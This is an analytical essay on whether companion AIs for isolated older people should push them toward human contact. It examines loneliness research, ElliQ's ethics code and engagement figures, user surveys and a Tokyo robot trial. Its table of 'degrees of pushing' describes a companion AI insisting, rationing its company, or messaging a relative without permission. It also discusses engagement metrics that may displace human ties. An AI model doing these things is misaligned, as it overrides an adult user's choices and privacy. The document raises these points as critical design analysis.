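# Should a companion AI for isolated older people push them toward human contact?

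## Loneliness, isolation and what pushing could mean

A companion AI is a conversational system, with or without a robot body, that people use for company as well as for tasks. Companies sell these systems to older people who live alone, and researchers provide them in trials. Their designers have to decide how far to steer users toward other people.

The choice of whether to push comes up in ordinary conversation. Suppose a woman of 82 who lives alone tells her companion AI on a Friday evening that she has spoken to nobody else all week. It could reply, "That sounds like a quiet week. Shall we do the crossword?", which keeps her company without suggesting she talk to anyone else. Or it could ask, "Would you like me to ring your daughter?", which turns the conversation toward another person. A designer who prefers one of these replies has taken a view on whether anything is wrong with her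 week, and what. Her remark alone does not settle that, since she may be miserable or may have enjoyed the peace.

### Two conditions and two questionnaires

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, so only the person can report it. Social isolation is the fact of having few ties or little contact with people. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in *Strengthening social connection through age-friendly cities and communities* (2026), a guide for local planners, and stresses that many people have one without the other.

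*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a man in his sixties under the name Richard. He never married, has no children and lives alone, so he may well be isolated, but researchers could not know whether he was lonely without asking him. Conversely, a widow could move in with her son's family, eat with five people every evening and still have nobody to confide in. More contact might do little for her, and Richard might not want it. Bennett also reports a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely, isolated or both. Only about 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious lack of contact.

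The standard questionnaire for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The psychologist Daniel Russell published its third version in 1996, and SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* lists all twenty questions. Respondents answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Eleven questions concern something unwelcome, such as "How often do you feel left out?", and nine concern something good, such as "How often do you feel part of a group of friends?" Researchers reverse the scores on those nine, so "always" counts as 1 and "never" as 4. They then add up the scores, as in the Japanese study *Relationships between Loneliness and Occupational Dysfunction in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, to get a total between 20 and 80, with higher totals indicating greater loneliness. Somebody who answers "sometimes" to every question scores 51.

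Shorter forms of the scale make comparison harder, because a one-point change is hard to interpret without knowing which form produced it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) used three questions with totals from 3 to 9. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-question form on which a low score means more loneliness.

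Many researchers on ageing measure isolation with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, or LSNS-6, whose wording appears in PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016). Three questions are about relatives. One is "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" The other two are about how many relatives the respondent could talk to about private matters and how many she could call on for help. The remaining three are the same questions about friends, including friends in the neighbourhood. Each answer scores 0 for "none", 1 for "one", 2 for "two", 3 for "three or four", 4 for "five through eight" and 5 for "nine or more". Totals run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 counts as isolated. If the woman of 82 has no friends left but has a daughter and a son who phone every month, and she trusts and could call on both, she scores 2 on each family question and 0 on the rest,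 for a total of 6.

Two features of the LSNS-6 matter for judging a companion AI. Four of the six questions are about people the respondent feels at ease with or close to, so the total partly reflects closeness. The score also depends on the number of people, not how much time she spends with them, so it does not change if a daughter who used to phone monthly starts to phone every day. A companion AI could therefore bring about much more contact with the same two relatives without changing the score.

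### How common the problem is, and how harmful

One person in six worldwide is lonely, according to the WHO Commission on Social Connection (*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death*, 2025). WHO estimates that 12% of people aged 60 and over are lonely, compared with 21% of adolescents, but warns that stigma, cultural norms and survey design may hide some loneliness among older people. It has no separate global estimate for people over 80. Isolation appears to be much more common than loneliness among older people, at 25–34%, but that estimate is not based on a large multi-country survey.

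Together, these figures imply that more than half of isolated older people would not report feeling lonely, even if every lonely older person were also isolated. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different surveys and older people may under-report loneliness. Still, a companion AI that treated every quiet week as a problem would often be responding to distress that its user does not report.

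The Commission links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) pooled 86 studies that followed older adults over time. Isolated people died at a rate 35% higher than others, people living alone at a rate 21% higher and lonely people at a rate 14% higher. An earlier meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *Loneliness without an epidemic*, covered 90 studies and 2.2 million people of varying ages and found increases of 32% for isolation and 14% for loneliness. In 2015, Holt-Lunstad and colleagues estimated a larger increase for loneliness, 26%, in research that was also not limited to older people.

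The results behind these averages vary widely. In the pooled studies, living alone was associated with a 49% higher death rate among men but only a 7% higher rate among women, and the increase among women could be due to chance. Nakou and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the research on loneliness and isolation, which would make the pooled figures too high.

All of these are associations. Poor health can keep people at home, make them lonely and kill them without the loneliness contributing to their deaths. In *The unique and synergistic effects of social isolation and loneliness*, a twenty-year study of older men and women, loneliness no longer predicted death once the researchers controlled for health, income and education, but having no partner or little contact with one's children still did. *Chronic loneliness and isolation phenotypes, incident functional impairment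 and mortality in England*, which covers 2004 to 2018, reports a similar result for lasting loneliness after adjusting for health. But if loneliness shortens life by damaging health, controlling for health hides that effect.

Genetic methods can partly separate cause from effect. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers use gene variants that make people slightly more prone to loneliness. People carry these variants from conception, so later illness cannot have produced them. Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, combined this method with comparisons between siblings and ordinary statistical adjustment. All three approaches suggested that loneliness worsens depression, reduces happiness and harms other aspects of mental health. Depression also increased loneliness. They found no consistent evidence that loneliness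 affects heart disease, stroke or diabetes, and their genetic estimate for death was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions*, found a 28% higher death rate among isolated people, but their genetic analyses gave little support to the idea that isolation causes the diseases that accompany it. Both teams relied heavily on UK Biobank, a British health database whose volunteers were 56 on average when they joined, a generation younger than many users of companion robots. Current evidence supports relieving loneliness more strongly for the sake of how people feel than for how long they live.

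Randomised trials give causal evidence for a narrower claim, that human company can reduce loneliness in older people. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021) studied 240 clients of a US meal-delivery service and found that four weeks of phone calls from briefly trained lay people reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety. In a trial of 119 people over 65 in south-east Spain, Hernández-López and colleagues found that weekly half-hour calls from nursing students over nine months reduced loneliness relative to a control group but did not improve quality of life. In both trials somebody else rang the older person, so neither tested whether users would act on an AI's suggestion to call a daughter, for example, or whether that call would help them as much as one they received unasked.

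### Degrees of pushing

"Pushing" covers very different behaviour. The table sets out six degrees of it, with an example of each for the woman of 82.

| Degree | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Says nothing about human contact | "Shall we do the crossword?" |
| Warm response | Shows interest when the user mentions people, and proposes nothing | "A whole week is a long time. How has it been?" |
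| Offer of help | Offers to arrange contact after the user has given an opening | "If you feel like talking to your daughter, I can place the call." |
| Unprompted suggestion | Proposes contact without any cue from the user | Next morning: "The choir meets at two. Why not go along?" |
| Insistence | Repeats the proposal after a refusal, or rations its own company | "Let's chat again once you have phoned someone." |
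| Acting without asking | Contacts other people without the user's permission | A message to the daughter: "Your mother has spoken to nobody this week." |

A contact suggestion is any message in which the AI proposes that the user call, meet or join other people. It can be an offer of help, an unprompted suggestion or insistence.

The pressure on the user rises unevenly down the table. When the AI offers help, the user has already chosen the subject. When it makes an unprompted suggestion, the AI chooses the subject, but she can end the matter by saying no. If it insists, she has to refuse again or lose company that she may not have anywhere else. If it acts without asking, she has no chance to refuse, and it also passes on something she said in private. This last case is very different if she agreed beforehand. For example, if she told the AI to alert her daughter after three days of silence,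 it is following her instruction when it sends the message.

Richard's story shows that little pushing may be necessary. He was one of 34 people over 50, all living alone, who received an Amazon Echo voice assistant in a study led by Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. According to Bennett, he used it to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time. Participants got help getting started and instructions to use the device every day, and video calls were among the suggested uses. Over three months, loneliness fell slightly across the group, and more among those whose device had a screen. The robot ElliQ, by contrast, was designed to promote human contact. Whether a machine may insist that a competent adult seek contact is a question of paternalism, which the cases of two robot owners illustrate.

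### Displacement and compensation

The case for pushing also depends on how a companion AI that isn't designed to push affects a person's other relationships. There are two rival hypotheses.

Displacement means that a companion AI takes up time that would otherwise go to people, or meets a need that people would otherwise meet. For example, an 82-year-old woman spends a pleasant hour with it on Friday and so does not ring her daughter. If this is typical, human contact falls as use of the AI rises. Her loneliness may ease that evening but should grow over the following months as her ties weaken. People who start with the most human contact could lose the most of it.

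Compensation means that the AI provides company to someone who would otherwise have had none. Human contact then stays roughly the same while loneliness falls, especially among people with few relatives or friends. Chen and colleagues reason similarly that a person with few confidants may value an extra chance to voice worries, while the same conversation adds less for someone who already has such talks with family.

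The two hypotheses give a designer different reasons to push for human contact. If the machine displaces human contact, suggesting contact helps repair the damage. If it compensates for missing contact, it does no such damage, and the argument for pushing has to rest on something that people provide and the machine does not, such as practical help or a relationship in which the older person is also needed.

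A companion AI could reduce both an older person's loneliness and their human contact, and mixed results like this are the hardest to judge. This could happen if loneliness is part of what prompts the person to phone someone. Researchers would record a success if they measured only loneliness and a harm if they measured only contact. A one-time survey also cannot separate the AI's effect from the possibility that lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion AI.

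The company that sells a companion AI has a financial interest in how much people use it. If it charges by usage, it loses income when users spend time elsewhere, and if it charges a monthly fee, customers who seldom use the machine may cancel. A successful suggestion to contact family may leave the machine idle for a weekend while a user visits her daughter. Engagement, meaning how often and how long a person uses the system, is also far easier to measure than alternatives such as human contact, because the company's logs record conversations with the machine but not lunch with a friend. A product team that improves what it can count may drift toward longer conversations without anyone intending to keep old people at home.

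This incentive weakens when someone other than the user pays. A daughter who covers the subscription may cancel it if her mother stops calling, and a public agency that buys a hundred machines can ask for evidence of reduced loneliness before it renews the contract. If the agency asks for hours of use instead, the company has the same reason to prefer engagement as it would under a usage fee.

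## ElliQ, a robot designed to promote human contact

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp, has no face, stands next to a touch screen and cannot move around the home. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics began selling it in 2022, and many users have received theirs free from a public agency or health organisation. The company commits in its ethics code to promoting human contact, yet it also advertises how often people interact with the robot. ElliQ is therefore a good case for studying whether one product can promote human contact and also attract frequent use.

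### From sensing a person to making a suggestion

Voice assistants such as Alexa mostly wait for a command, whereas ElliQ often speaks first. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The robot senses its surroundings through a camera and a microphone, and its software takes into account the user's habits and interests, the mood of what she has been saying, the events of her day and how she responded to earlier suggestions.

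Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, says in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025) that algorithms turn these signals into a confidence score for whether this is a good moment to approach this person. The score determines how intrusive the approach will be. At its most intrusive, the robot turns toward the person and starts talking. At other times it lights up or flashes something on the screen, which they can ignore.

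Suppose the 82-year-old woman comes into her kitchen at ten, when she usually has coffee and is willing to chat. The robot might greet her and suggest a quiz. If she turns down quizzes several mornings in a row but accepts music, it should offer music more often. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) points out that the software is proprietary, so it is unclear to outsiders how it learns this. The company also updates the software every three to four weeks.

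A robot that learns from refusals could end up encouraging less human contact. Someone who has withdrawn from other people will probably turn down phone calls more often than music. If the robot learned only from what she accepted, it would gradually stop suggesting calls, even though she may have less contact than any other user. The company could prevent this by setting a minimum number of contact suggestions, but the robot would then keep suggesting something she refuses.

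Goals partly solve the problem, because the user agrees to them in advance. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that ElliQ and the user negotiate her wellness goals. A relative can also propose a goal. If a daughter would like her mother to ring a friend every week, the robot suggests this to the mother and promotes it only if she agrees. Later reminders to ring the friend then support a goal she has chosen, even if she did not ask for a reminder that morning.

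Accounts differ on whether doctors and nurses need the same consent. In *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026), Skuler says they do. Berlinger and colleagues write that once a user has connected the robot to her health professionals, those professionals set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

ElliQ can offer to set up a phone or video call, and it suggests local events. Fortune (2022) describes a robot that reminded its owner to socialise and asked, when she came home from a walk, whether she had met anyone interesting. These offers of help and unprompted suggestions fall in the middle of the range of pushing set out earlier. ElliQ can also notify a caregiver when the user is unwell. That would be acting without asking, unless the user had given permission beforehand, as the company's ethics code requires for any sharing of user data.

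### What "Human connection first" commits the company to

Skuler drafted the first version of the code in 2016, before the product existed. The current version, dated May 2026, appears in Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI* and has six principles. Among other things, the company promises that its AI will never pose as a human or exploit the relationship to sell users more products.

Under the principle "Human connection first", AI should strengthen relationships between people, not replace them. To avoid over-reliance, the robot "actively creates and promotes opportunities for interactions between the user and other people". It also "limits its overtures for interaction with the user on a daily basis".

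Neither measure is enough alone. A robot that suggested five phone calls a day could still spend the rest of the day chatting with the person itself, and one that only kept quiet would leave an isolated person in silence. The limit is also the only part of the principle that requires the company to give up some engagement.

However, the code gives no number for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise. The limit covers only approaches by the robot, not how long a conversation lasts or how often the user starts one. It is also unclear whether a suggestion to contact someone counts as an overture. If it does, the limit could reduce the suggestions that the principle is meant to encourage.

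The code is also unclear about a user who says she likes being alone. The section "Benevolence and user wellbeing" says the robot's unprompted recommendations should follow the user's wishes "when possible", but the introduction says her wishes guide all interactions. If the introduction is right, ElliQ should stop suggesting calls if she asks it to, and human connection comes first only for people who want it. That seems the better reading for a competent adult, but the principle's title suggests otherwise.

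In a preprint from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Berlinger and colleagues argue that because the principle limits interaction, it implies that metrics and marketing are ethically unsound if they put interaction with an AI companion ahead of interaction with people. Two of the paper's seven authors, Skuler and product lead Gili Ilan, work for the robot's maker, according to its disclosure. The paper is a close reading of company documents that two of its authors helped write, so it is evidence of what the company intends but little evidence of how the robot behaves in people's homes. Skuler has nonetheless put his name to a standard that applies to his own company's advertising.

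### Fifty-five interactions a day

Intuition Robotics' *Emotional AI. Benevolent human-robot relationships*, a page aimed at companies that might license the technology, advertises "55+ daily interactions per user". A chart on the page compares this with 6.3 for ChatGPT, 2.8 for Alexa and 0.3 for Siri. The page also lists "Human connection first" among the company's principles.

Users in New York's pilot programme interacted with the robot about 30 times a day. Skuler gave a figure of 45 in January 2026, and participants in a Washington State pilot averaged 60. These numbers come from different groups, so they do not show that use has risen over time.

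It is also unclear who starts these interactions. The chart is labelled "Average voice interactions initiated per user, per day", which could mean that users start all 55 or that the robot starts some of them. Skuler told Wessling that the AI starts around 60% of interactions. If that share applies to the 55, the robot starts 33 a day, or one every 29 minutes over a sixteen-hour day, and the user starts 22. The comparison with ChatGPT would then be misleading, since users start nearly all of ChatGPT's conversations, although 22 is still more than three times 6.3. If users start all 55, the same share would mean that the robot starts more than 80 others, or one every twelve minutes. The first reading is more plausible, but even 33 a day is a lot, given that the robot's maker promises restraint.

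An "interaction" may be brief, though. Participants in the Washington pilot averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). At 60 interactions a day, that is about one activity for every 80 interactions. Most of the rest could be greetings, reminders or single remarks. The owner in the Fortune article spent 60 to 90 minutes a day with her robot. If they had 55 exchanges in that time, each would average one to two minutes, and she would have most of the day free for other people.

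In principle, the advertising can be consistent with the code. A robot can keep to a daily limit of 40 approaches and still reach 55 interactions, and some of those may be offers to ring a sister. The advertisement is harder to reconcile with the standard that Berlinger and colleagues read into the code, because it presents a high number of interactions as an achievement in itself and gives no figure for calls, visits or outings that followed from them.

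Broadbent and colleagues report that the company can classify a user's "trust" in ElliQ by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of her interactions with it. Oitzman and Demaitre describe trust as a central metric for the company. A team that tried to raise trust by this measure would also be raising engagement. A user who talked to the robot less because she had joined a choir could appear to trust it less.

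The company could settle much of this from its own records. It could publish the daily limit, how often the robot reaches it, and whether lights and screen messages count toward it. It could also report what share of the robot's approaches are suggestions to contact someone, how many users accept them, and how many calls they make as a result. Data on the heaviest users would be particularly useful. If the robot approaches them less, the limit is working as the code requires, but if it approaches them more because they usually respond, the software is encouraging the reliance that the code is supposed to prevent.

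The company cannot tell from its logs whether a user has stopped seeing her neighbour. It could randomly give some users a low limit on interactions and others a high one for several months, then compare how often each group saw or spoke to other people. If the high-limit group had less human contact, that would be evidence that the robot was displacing it. If they had the same amount or more, the number of interactions would be much less worrying.

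### What the user surveys found

The most detailed published survey is in a paper by Broadbent, Skuler, Ilan and colleagues. Fifteen programmes in the United States and Canada had provided ElliQ free to older people. The survey went to 278 users with at least 30 days of use, and 173 (62%) responded. On average, respondents had registered more than nine months earlier.

Of those who responded, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely in the robot's presence, and 74% said that their quality of life was better or very much better since getting it. Only 56% agreed or strongly agreed that it helped them connect to other people. This last result is the most relevant, because "Human connection first" is one of the robot's principles.

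The gap between 80% and 56% means that at least 24% of respondents felt less lonely with the robot without agreeing that it helped them connect to anyone. Their relief probably came from the robot's own company. That would fit either compensation or displacement, and the survey cannot distinguish the two because it did not count calls or visits.

The New York State Office for the Aging reported a figure for loneliness of 95% from 107 users, some of whom were also among the 173. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) gives a figure of 95.9% for the survey of 173 people. The difference from 80% probably comes from counting milder agreement, since the quality-of-life figure also rises, from 74% to 90%, when "somewhat better" is included.

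| Survey | Respondents | Less lonely | Connection to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen programmes, as reported by Broadbent and colleagues | 173 of 278 | 80% | 56% say it helps them connect to other people |
| The same survey, as reported by the company | 173 of 278 | 95.9% | – |
| New York, early sample | 107 | 95% | – |
| New York, third year | "N=834" | 94% | 79% feel more connected to the outside world |
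| Washington State pilot | Not stated | 95% | – |
| Company survey reported in January 2026 | Not stated | 93% | 85% feel more connected to the outside world |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, wrote that ElliQ had reduced loneliness "by 95%". This almost certainly means that 95% of respondents reported some reduction. If loneliness itself had fallen by 95%, someone who scored 51 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale would have dropped to about 22, almost the lowest possible score. The "N=834" for New York's third year may count robots rather than respondents, since Fortune reported that New York officials bought 834 robots in 2022. And a robot that reads out the news could make people feel connected to "the outside world" without connecting them to other people.

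The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. People may accept a robot at a low point, after a death or during a hard winter, and some would have felt better a few months later without it. The robot also comes with human attention. Users had technical problems, and Broadbent and colleagues conclude that programmes need a support line and technicians who can visit. Those visits may themselves help somebody who sees few people. The company's 2023 post describes the respondents as "a randomized group of users", which may mean that they were chosen at random for the survey. But nobody assigned people at random to have a robot or go without, so the survey does not show what the robot caused.

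Self-selection probably makes the results look better too. Everyone in the survey had accepted a robot and used it for at least 30 days, and respondents had used it on more days than non-respondents. If none of the 105 non-respondents had benefited, about 50% of all 278 users would have felt less lonely, and the robot would have helped about 35% connect to others. Those are the lowest possible figures, and the true ones are probably higher. The 30-day rule may matter less, since the company reports that 97% of users keep the robot that long.

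ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself. Broadbent and colleagues explain that it did so after at least 30 days, to give companionship time to develop. Many long-term users in earlier tests considered the robot a friend, and people may be reluctant to tell a friend that its company has not helped. A researcher could have asked the same questions by telephone without that pressure.

Users judge the robot's effect on them by filling in the questionnaire, the seven-item Companion Robot Impact Scale. It does not compare their loneliness before and after. The team chose it because it was short and they considered the alternatives too difficult. Yet the company had already used a standard measure, the UCLA loneliness scale. According to an article in Generations, people who tested early versions of ElliQ had scored high on it beforehand. Repeating that scale in later programmes would at least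 have shown whether scores fell.

One randomised trial of ElliQ has taken place, but it appears to have no published results. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults*, a registry entry from Baycrest, a Canadian centre for the care of older people, describes a study of people aged 70 and over who lived alone. Researchers planned to recruit 100 people and enrolled 54. They randomly assigned participants either to use ElliQ for eight weeks or to wait eight weeks before receiving it. Loneliness and social isolation were among the outcomes. The registry lists the trial as completed.

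Even if it reported results, a study of that size could reliably detect only a large difference between the groups, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. After the 2024 paper, Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial in which half the participants had ElliQ and half had "something else". Comparing ElliQ with an alternative such as a weekly phone call would be a better test than comparing it with a waiting list, because it would show whether the robot offers more than regular attention does.

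### Complaints about unprompted speech

ElliQ starts conversations several times a day, and Broadbent and colleagues report that this surprised or annoyed some users. They do not say how many. They conclude that the robot best suits older people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active.

Other robots have drawn stronger complaints. Irfan and colleagues cite studies in which people found proactive features rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that a robot talked too much and threatened their independence. They also cite evidence that proactive behaviour can help with loneliness. Both can be true, because a person may resent an interruption and still benefit from the conversation that follows. But someone who finds the robot patronising may unplug it and lose that benefit.

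Users seem especially likely to find a suggestion to see other people patronising. A reminder to drink water implies only that a user might forget, while "Why not call a friend?" implies that they are alone and should do something about it. The question may also be painful if their friends have died. Skuler has described ElliQ as a "digital granddaughter" that gently nudges users toward medical appointments. People often accept reminders from a granddaughter because they know she cares about them, and they may be less willing to accept them from a robot.

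When a robot speaks and who else is present may matter as much as how it words things. Irfan and colleagues held workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 and over, who watched a short demonstration of a talking robot and discussed everyday situations. Participants wanted a robot to start conversations when they were alone but to listen quietly when other people were present. They also liked the idea of it offering to call family or friends. None of them had talked to the robot before or during the discussions, so these were expectations, and people may feel differently once a robot approaches them many times a day. Still, their preference suggests that a robot should stop talking when a visitor arrives, which would also protect human contact.

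### Medicaid coverage in Washington State

In March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced that Washington State would offer ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, Skuler said that Medicaid had never before fully reimbursed a social AI robot. The state did not cap how many eligible people could receive one. Coverage runs through two programmes that help people live at home instead of in an institution, and it includes younger adults with disabilities as well as older people.

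According to Skuler, the decision followed the success of the pilot run by a local agency for older people, in which 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness. The company's announcement also says that 43% felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot's presence and its links to family, friends and services. It doesn't explain how the two figures are related or mention a comparison group.

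The state's paperwork concerns whether a client needs a device. *Helping your clients stay healthy at home with ElliQ* (2026), Intuition Robotics' brochure for case managers, tells them to complete a designation form, an authorisation and a request for an exception to the usual rules. *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), a manual from Washington State's social services department (DSHS), sets out the general conditions for assistive technology under the larger of the two programmes. The client's care assessment must document a need that the device will address. The device must be the most cost-effective option, and purchases above $550 a year require an exception. Case managers must confirm that the client received the device.

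Washington State expanded this benefit in January 2026, but the $550 threshold still appears in Washington State DSHS's *Policy 4.26 Assistive Technology* (2026), which covers clients with developmental disabilities. The state also requires a professional's written recommendation for these clients. A case manager must discuss any cameras, tracking and data collection with the client, who must consent before receiving the device.

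These rules protect clients from unsuitable purchases and hidden surveillance, but they do not require evidence that a device reduces loneliness or increases human contact. Intuition Robotics' *Check your eligibility now* does not mention loneliness in its list of who may be eligible either. Applicants must live at home or be moving there, have Medicaid and a case manager, and be open to continuing in-home services. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults, told WAMC (2023) that New York State might need to look more closely at whom it considers eligible for its scheme, because a robot could harm the social life of an extremely lonely person.

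The definition of assistive technology also creates a problem for a robot intended to bring people together. Under Policy 4.26, a device that Community First Choice pays for must "increase a client's independence or substitute for human assistance" with daily living or health-related tasks. ElliQ's reminders can meet that test even if the client never calls a relative. The same policy describes another funding source for clients with developmental disabilities, which also covers devices intended to increase social engagement in the community. That criterion would be a more natural basis for judging "Human connection first".

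Skuler has said that insurers and public payers measure return on investment, and that ElliQ would be worthwhile if it gave somebody even one more year of independence. Many users would also value that year. But a payer can also save money by paying for fewer hours of home care, and the home-care worker may be one of the few people an isolated client sees each week. Under the manual, the need for personal care "is evaluated with the use of assistive devices", so a robot that took over reminders could in principle reduce the hours of human help a client qualifies for. The company presents ElliQ as a complement to in-person care. Washington could check whether the robot reduces paid care hours by comparing clients' hours before and after they receive it, and with those of similar clients who do not have one.

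## A robot trial in Tokyo and a survey in Guangzhou

ElliQ has no published randomised trial, but a Japanese robot called BOCCO emo does. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) compared lonely older people who had the robot for four weeks with others who did not, measuring loneliness and contact with other people. A survey of older people in Guangzhou, in southern China, has a weaker design, but it covers chatbots that generate their own replies, which BOCCO emo mostly did not do in the trial.

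### Four weeks with BOCCO emo

The trial ran in and around Tokyo from February 2023 to June 2024. Recruitment flyers offered daily conversation with a robot and did not stress loneliness. Participants had to be 65 or over, live alone, have no cognitive or physical impairment and score at least 6 on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. This threshold is low. A person who gives the second-lowest answer to all three questions meets it, and only 3 of 76 applicants scored below it.

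The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 73 people, 36 to the robot and 37 to a control group that received nothing until the trial ended. Sixty-eight people finished, 34 in each group. Their mean age was 82, and 64 of them were women.

Participants told the robot about their day or their worries, and it answered aloud. Every morning and evening it gave them a quiz, a small task or something about plants, and it reminded them about medication, meals and appointments. They averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with it, a tenth of the 55 interactions that Intuition Robotics advertises for ElliQ.

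| Outcome | Robot group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference in change (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0–25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0–24) | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with others per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

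Scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1. That is about one step of improvement on three of the scale's twenty questions. It is less than half the 7 points the researchers had assumed would be meaningful when they planned the trial.

Some of the improvement may have come from participants expecting to feel better, because everyone knew who had a robot and the control group had no substitute. Participants filled in the second questionnaire when staff came to collect the robot, so the trial does not show whether the benefit lasted after the robot was gone.

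### Contact with other people

The researchers asked participants how often they met friends or neighbours and how often they phoned or wrote to them, then asked the same about relatives. They converted the answers into a monthly total, which averaged about 37 contacts, or more than one a day. Many of these people were therefore lonely even though they were not short of contact.

The total number of contacts hardly changed in either group, but the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly two contacts a week or a similar gain. The trial therefore rules out a collapse in human contact within a month, but not a modest displacement, and four weeks is too short to show ties weakening slowly. The total also included each contact regardless of length, so a call that shrank from an hour to five minutes would not have changed it.

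Some participants described social benefits in their written remarks. An 84-year-old woman introduced the robot to her friends, and it became something to talk about. An 89-year-old woman enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through it. Murayama and Takase write that the robot led to more frequent social interaction, but only 5 of the 42 comments they coded were about this, and the measured totals do not support their claim.

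The remarks and the totals may both be accurate. A few people can see more of their families without changing the average for 34 people. A robot that gives friends something to discuss may improve a visit that would have happened anyway. A grandmother who received messages through the robot may not have counted them as phone calls. But the totals deserve more weight as evidence of the amount of contact, because both groups answered the questions about contact and only the robot group wrote remarks.

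The published description does not mention the robot suggesting that people call or meet others. It may have done so, but the researchers did not analyse the conversations, for privacy reasons. If such suggestions were rare, the result suggests that a month of company can relieve loneliness a little without prompting people to see others. A designer who also wants more human contact would then have to design for it separately.

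### People wrote the replies

In this trial, a trained human operator, not an AI, answered each voice message by writing a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, so a participant might hear from several of them in a week. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Only the reminders and the morning and evening activities ran automatically.

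BOCCO emo was therefore largely a way for people to talk to each other. A woman of 90 accurately described conversation with it as "similar to interpersonal communication". The average participant had about 150 exchanges over four weeks, many of them with operators, but the contact totals did not include the exchanges with operators.

This makes the trial closer to the telephone-call programmes in Texas and Spain than to a test of a companion AI. In all of them, a stranger paid regular attention to an older person, who then felt less lonely. Murayama and Takase argue that the result probably applies to automated robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. But people can describe two experiences similarly and still benefit more from one than the other. Their paper also reports that participants found the exchanges authentic because people, not AI, had written them.

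A language model might do better or worse than the operators. It can reply at once and talk for as long as the user likes, but some of the comfort may have come from knowing that somebody was listening. A trial could settle this by giving one group a robot with human replies, another a robot with AI replies, and a third no robot. Without that comparison, nobody can credit the 3.1 points to AI.

### Did people with less contact benefit more?

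The control group received the robot after the trial. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) pooled 67 people from both groups to see who improved most during their month with the robot. They sorted participants by how often they had contact beforehand: at least four times a week, one to three times a week, or less than once a week.

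Loneliness fell more among people with less contact, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. Each step toward less contact went with an extra fall of 2.1 points, so someone with less than weekly contact would have improved by about 4.3 points more than someone in the group with the most contact.

The evidence is weak, however, because everyone in the analysis had a robot, so there was no comparison group. People who had an unusually quiet or miserable month before the robot came would probably have felt better a month later anyway. This effect, regression to the mean, is an even more obvious problem for the study's other finding, that people who started out lonelier improved by 2.5 points more.

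The statistics are also borderline. The published confidence interval for contact, −4.31 to −0.04, is not centred on the estimate of −2.14. A symmetrical interval with the same lower limit would end just above zero. The researchers examined ten characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and present the result as a hypothesis for future trials.

The regression result is also hard to reconcile with the average changes in loneliness. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the original robot group and by 2.6 across the pooled sample, so the former control group must have improved by only about 1.5 points when it later received the robot. In the regression, however, the original robot group improved by 3.2 points less than the former controls. Adjusting for age, health and the other characteristics could reverse the order, but so large a reversal would be surprising in randomised groups.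 An error in coding the groups is one possible explanation. If the 1.5-point figure is right, the robot's second month-long trial had a much weaker result than its first.

Research on another robot suggests the opposite. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) found that older people who kept Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, seemed to accept it less the longer they used it, especially if they were lonely. Baisch and Kolling suggest that spending time with an artificial companion may make people more aware of their loneliness. Pleo is a very different machine, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the loneliest people will want a robot for longest.

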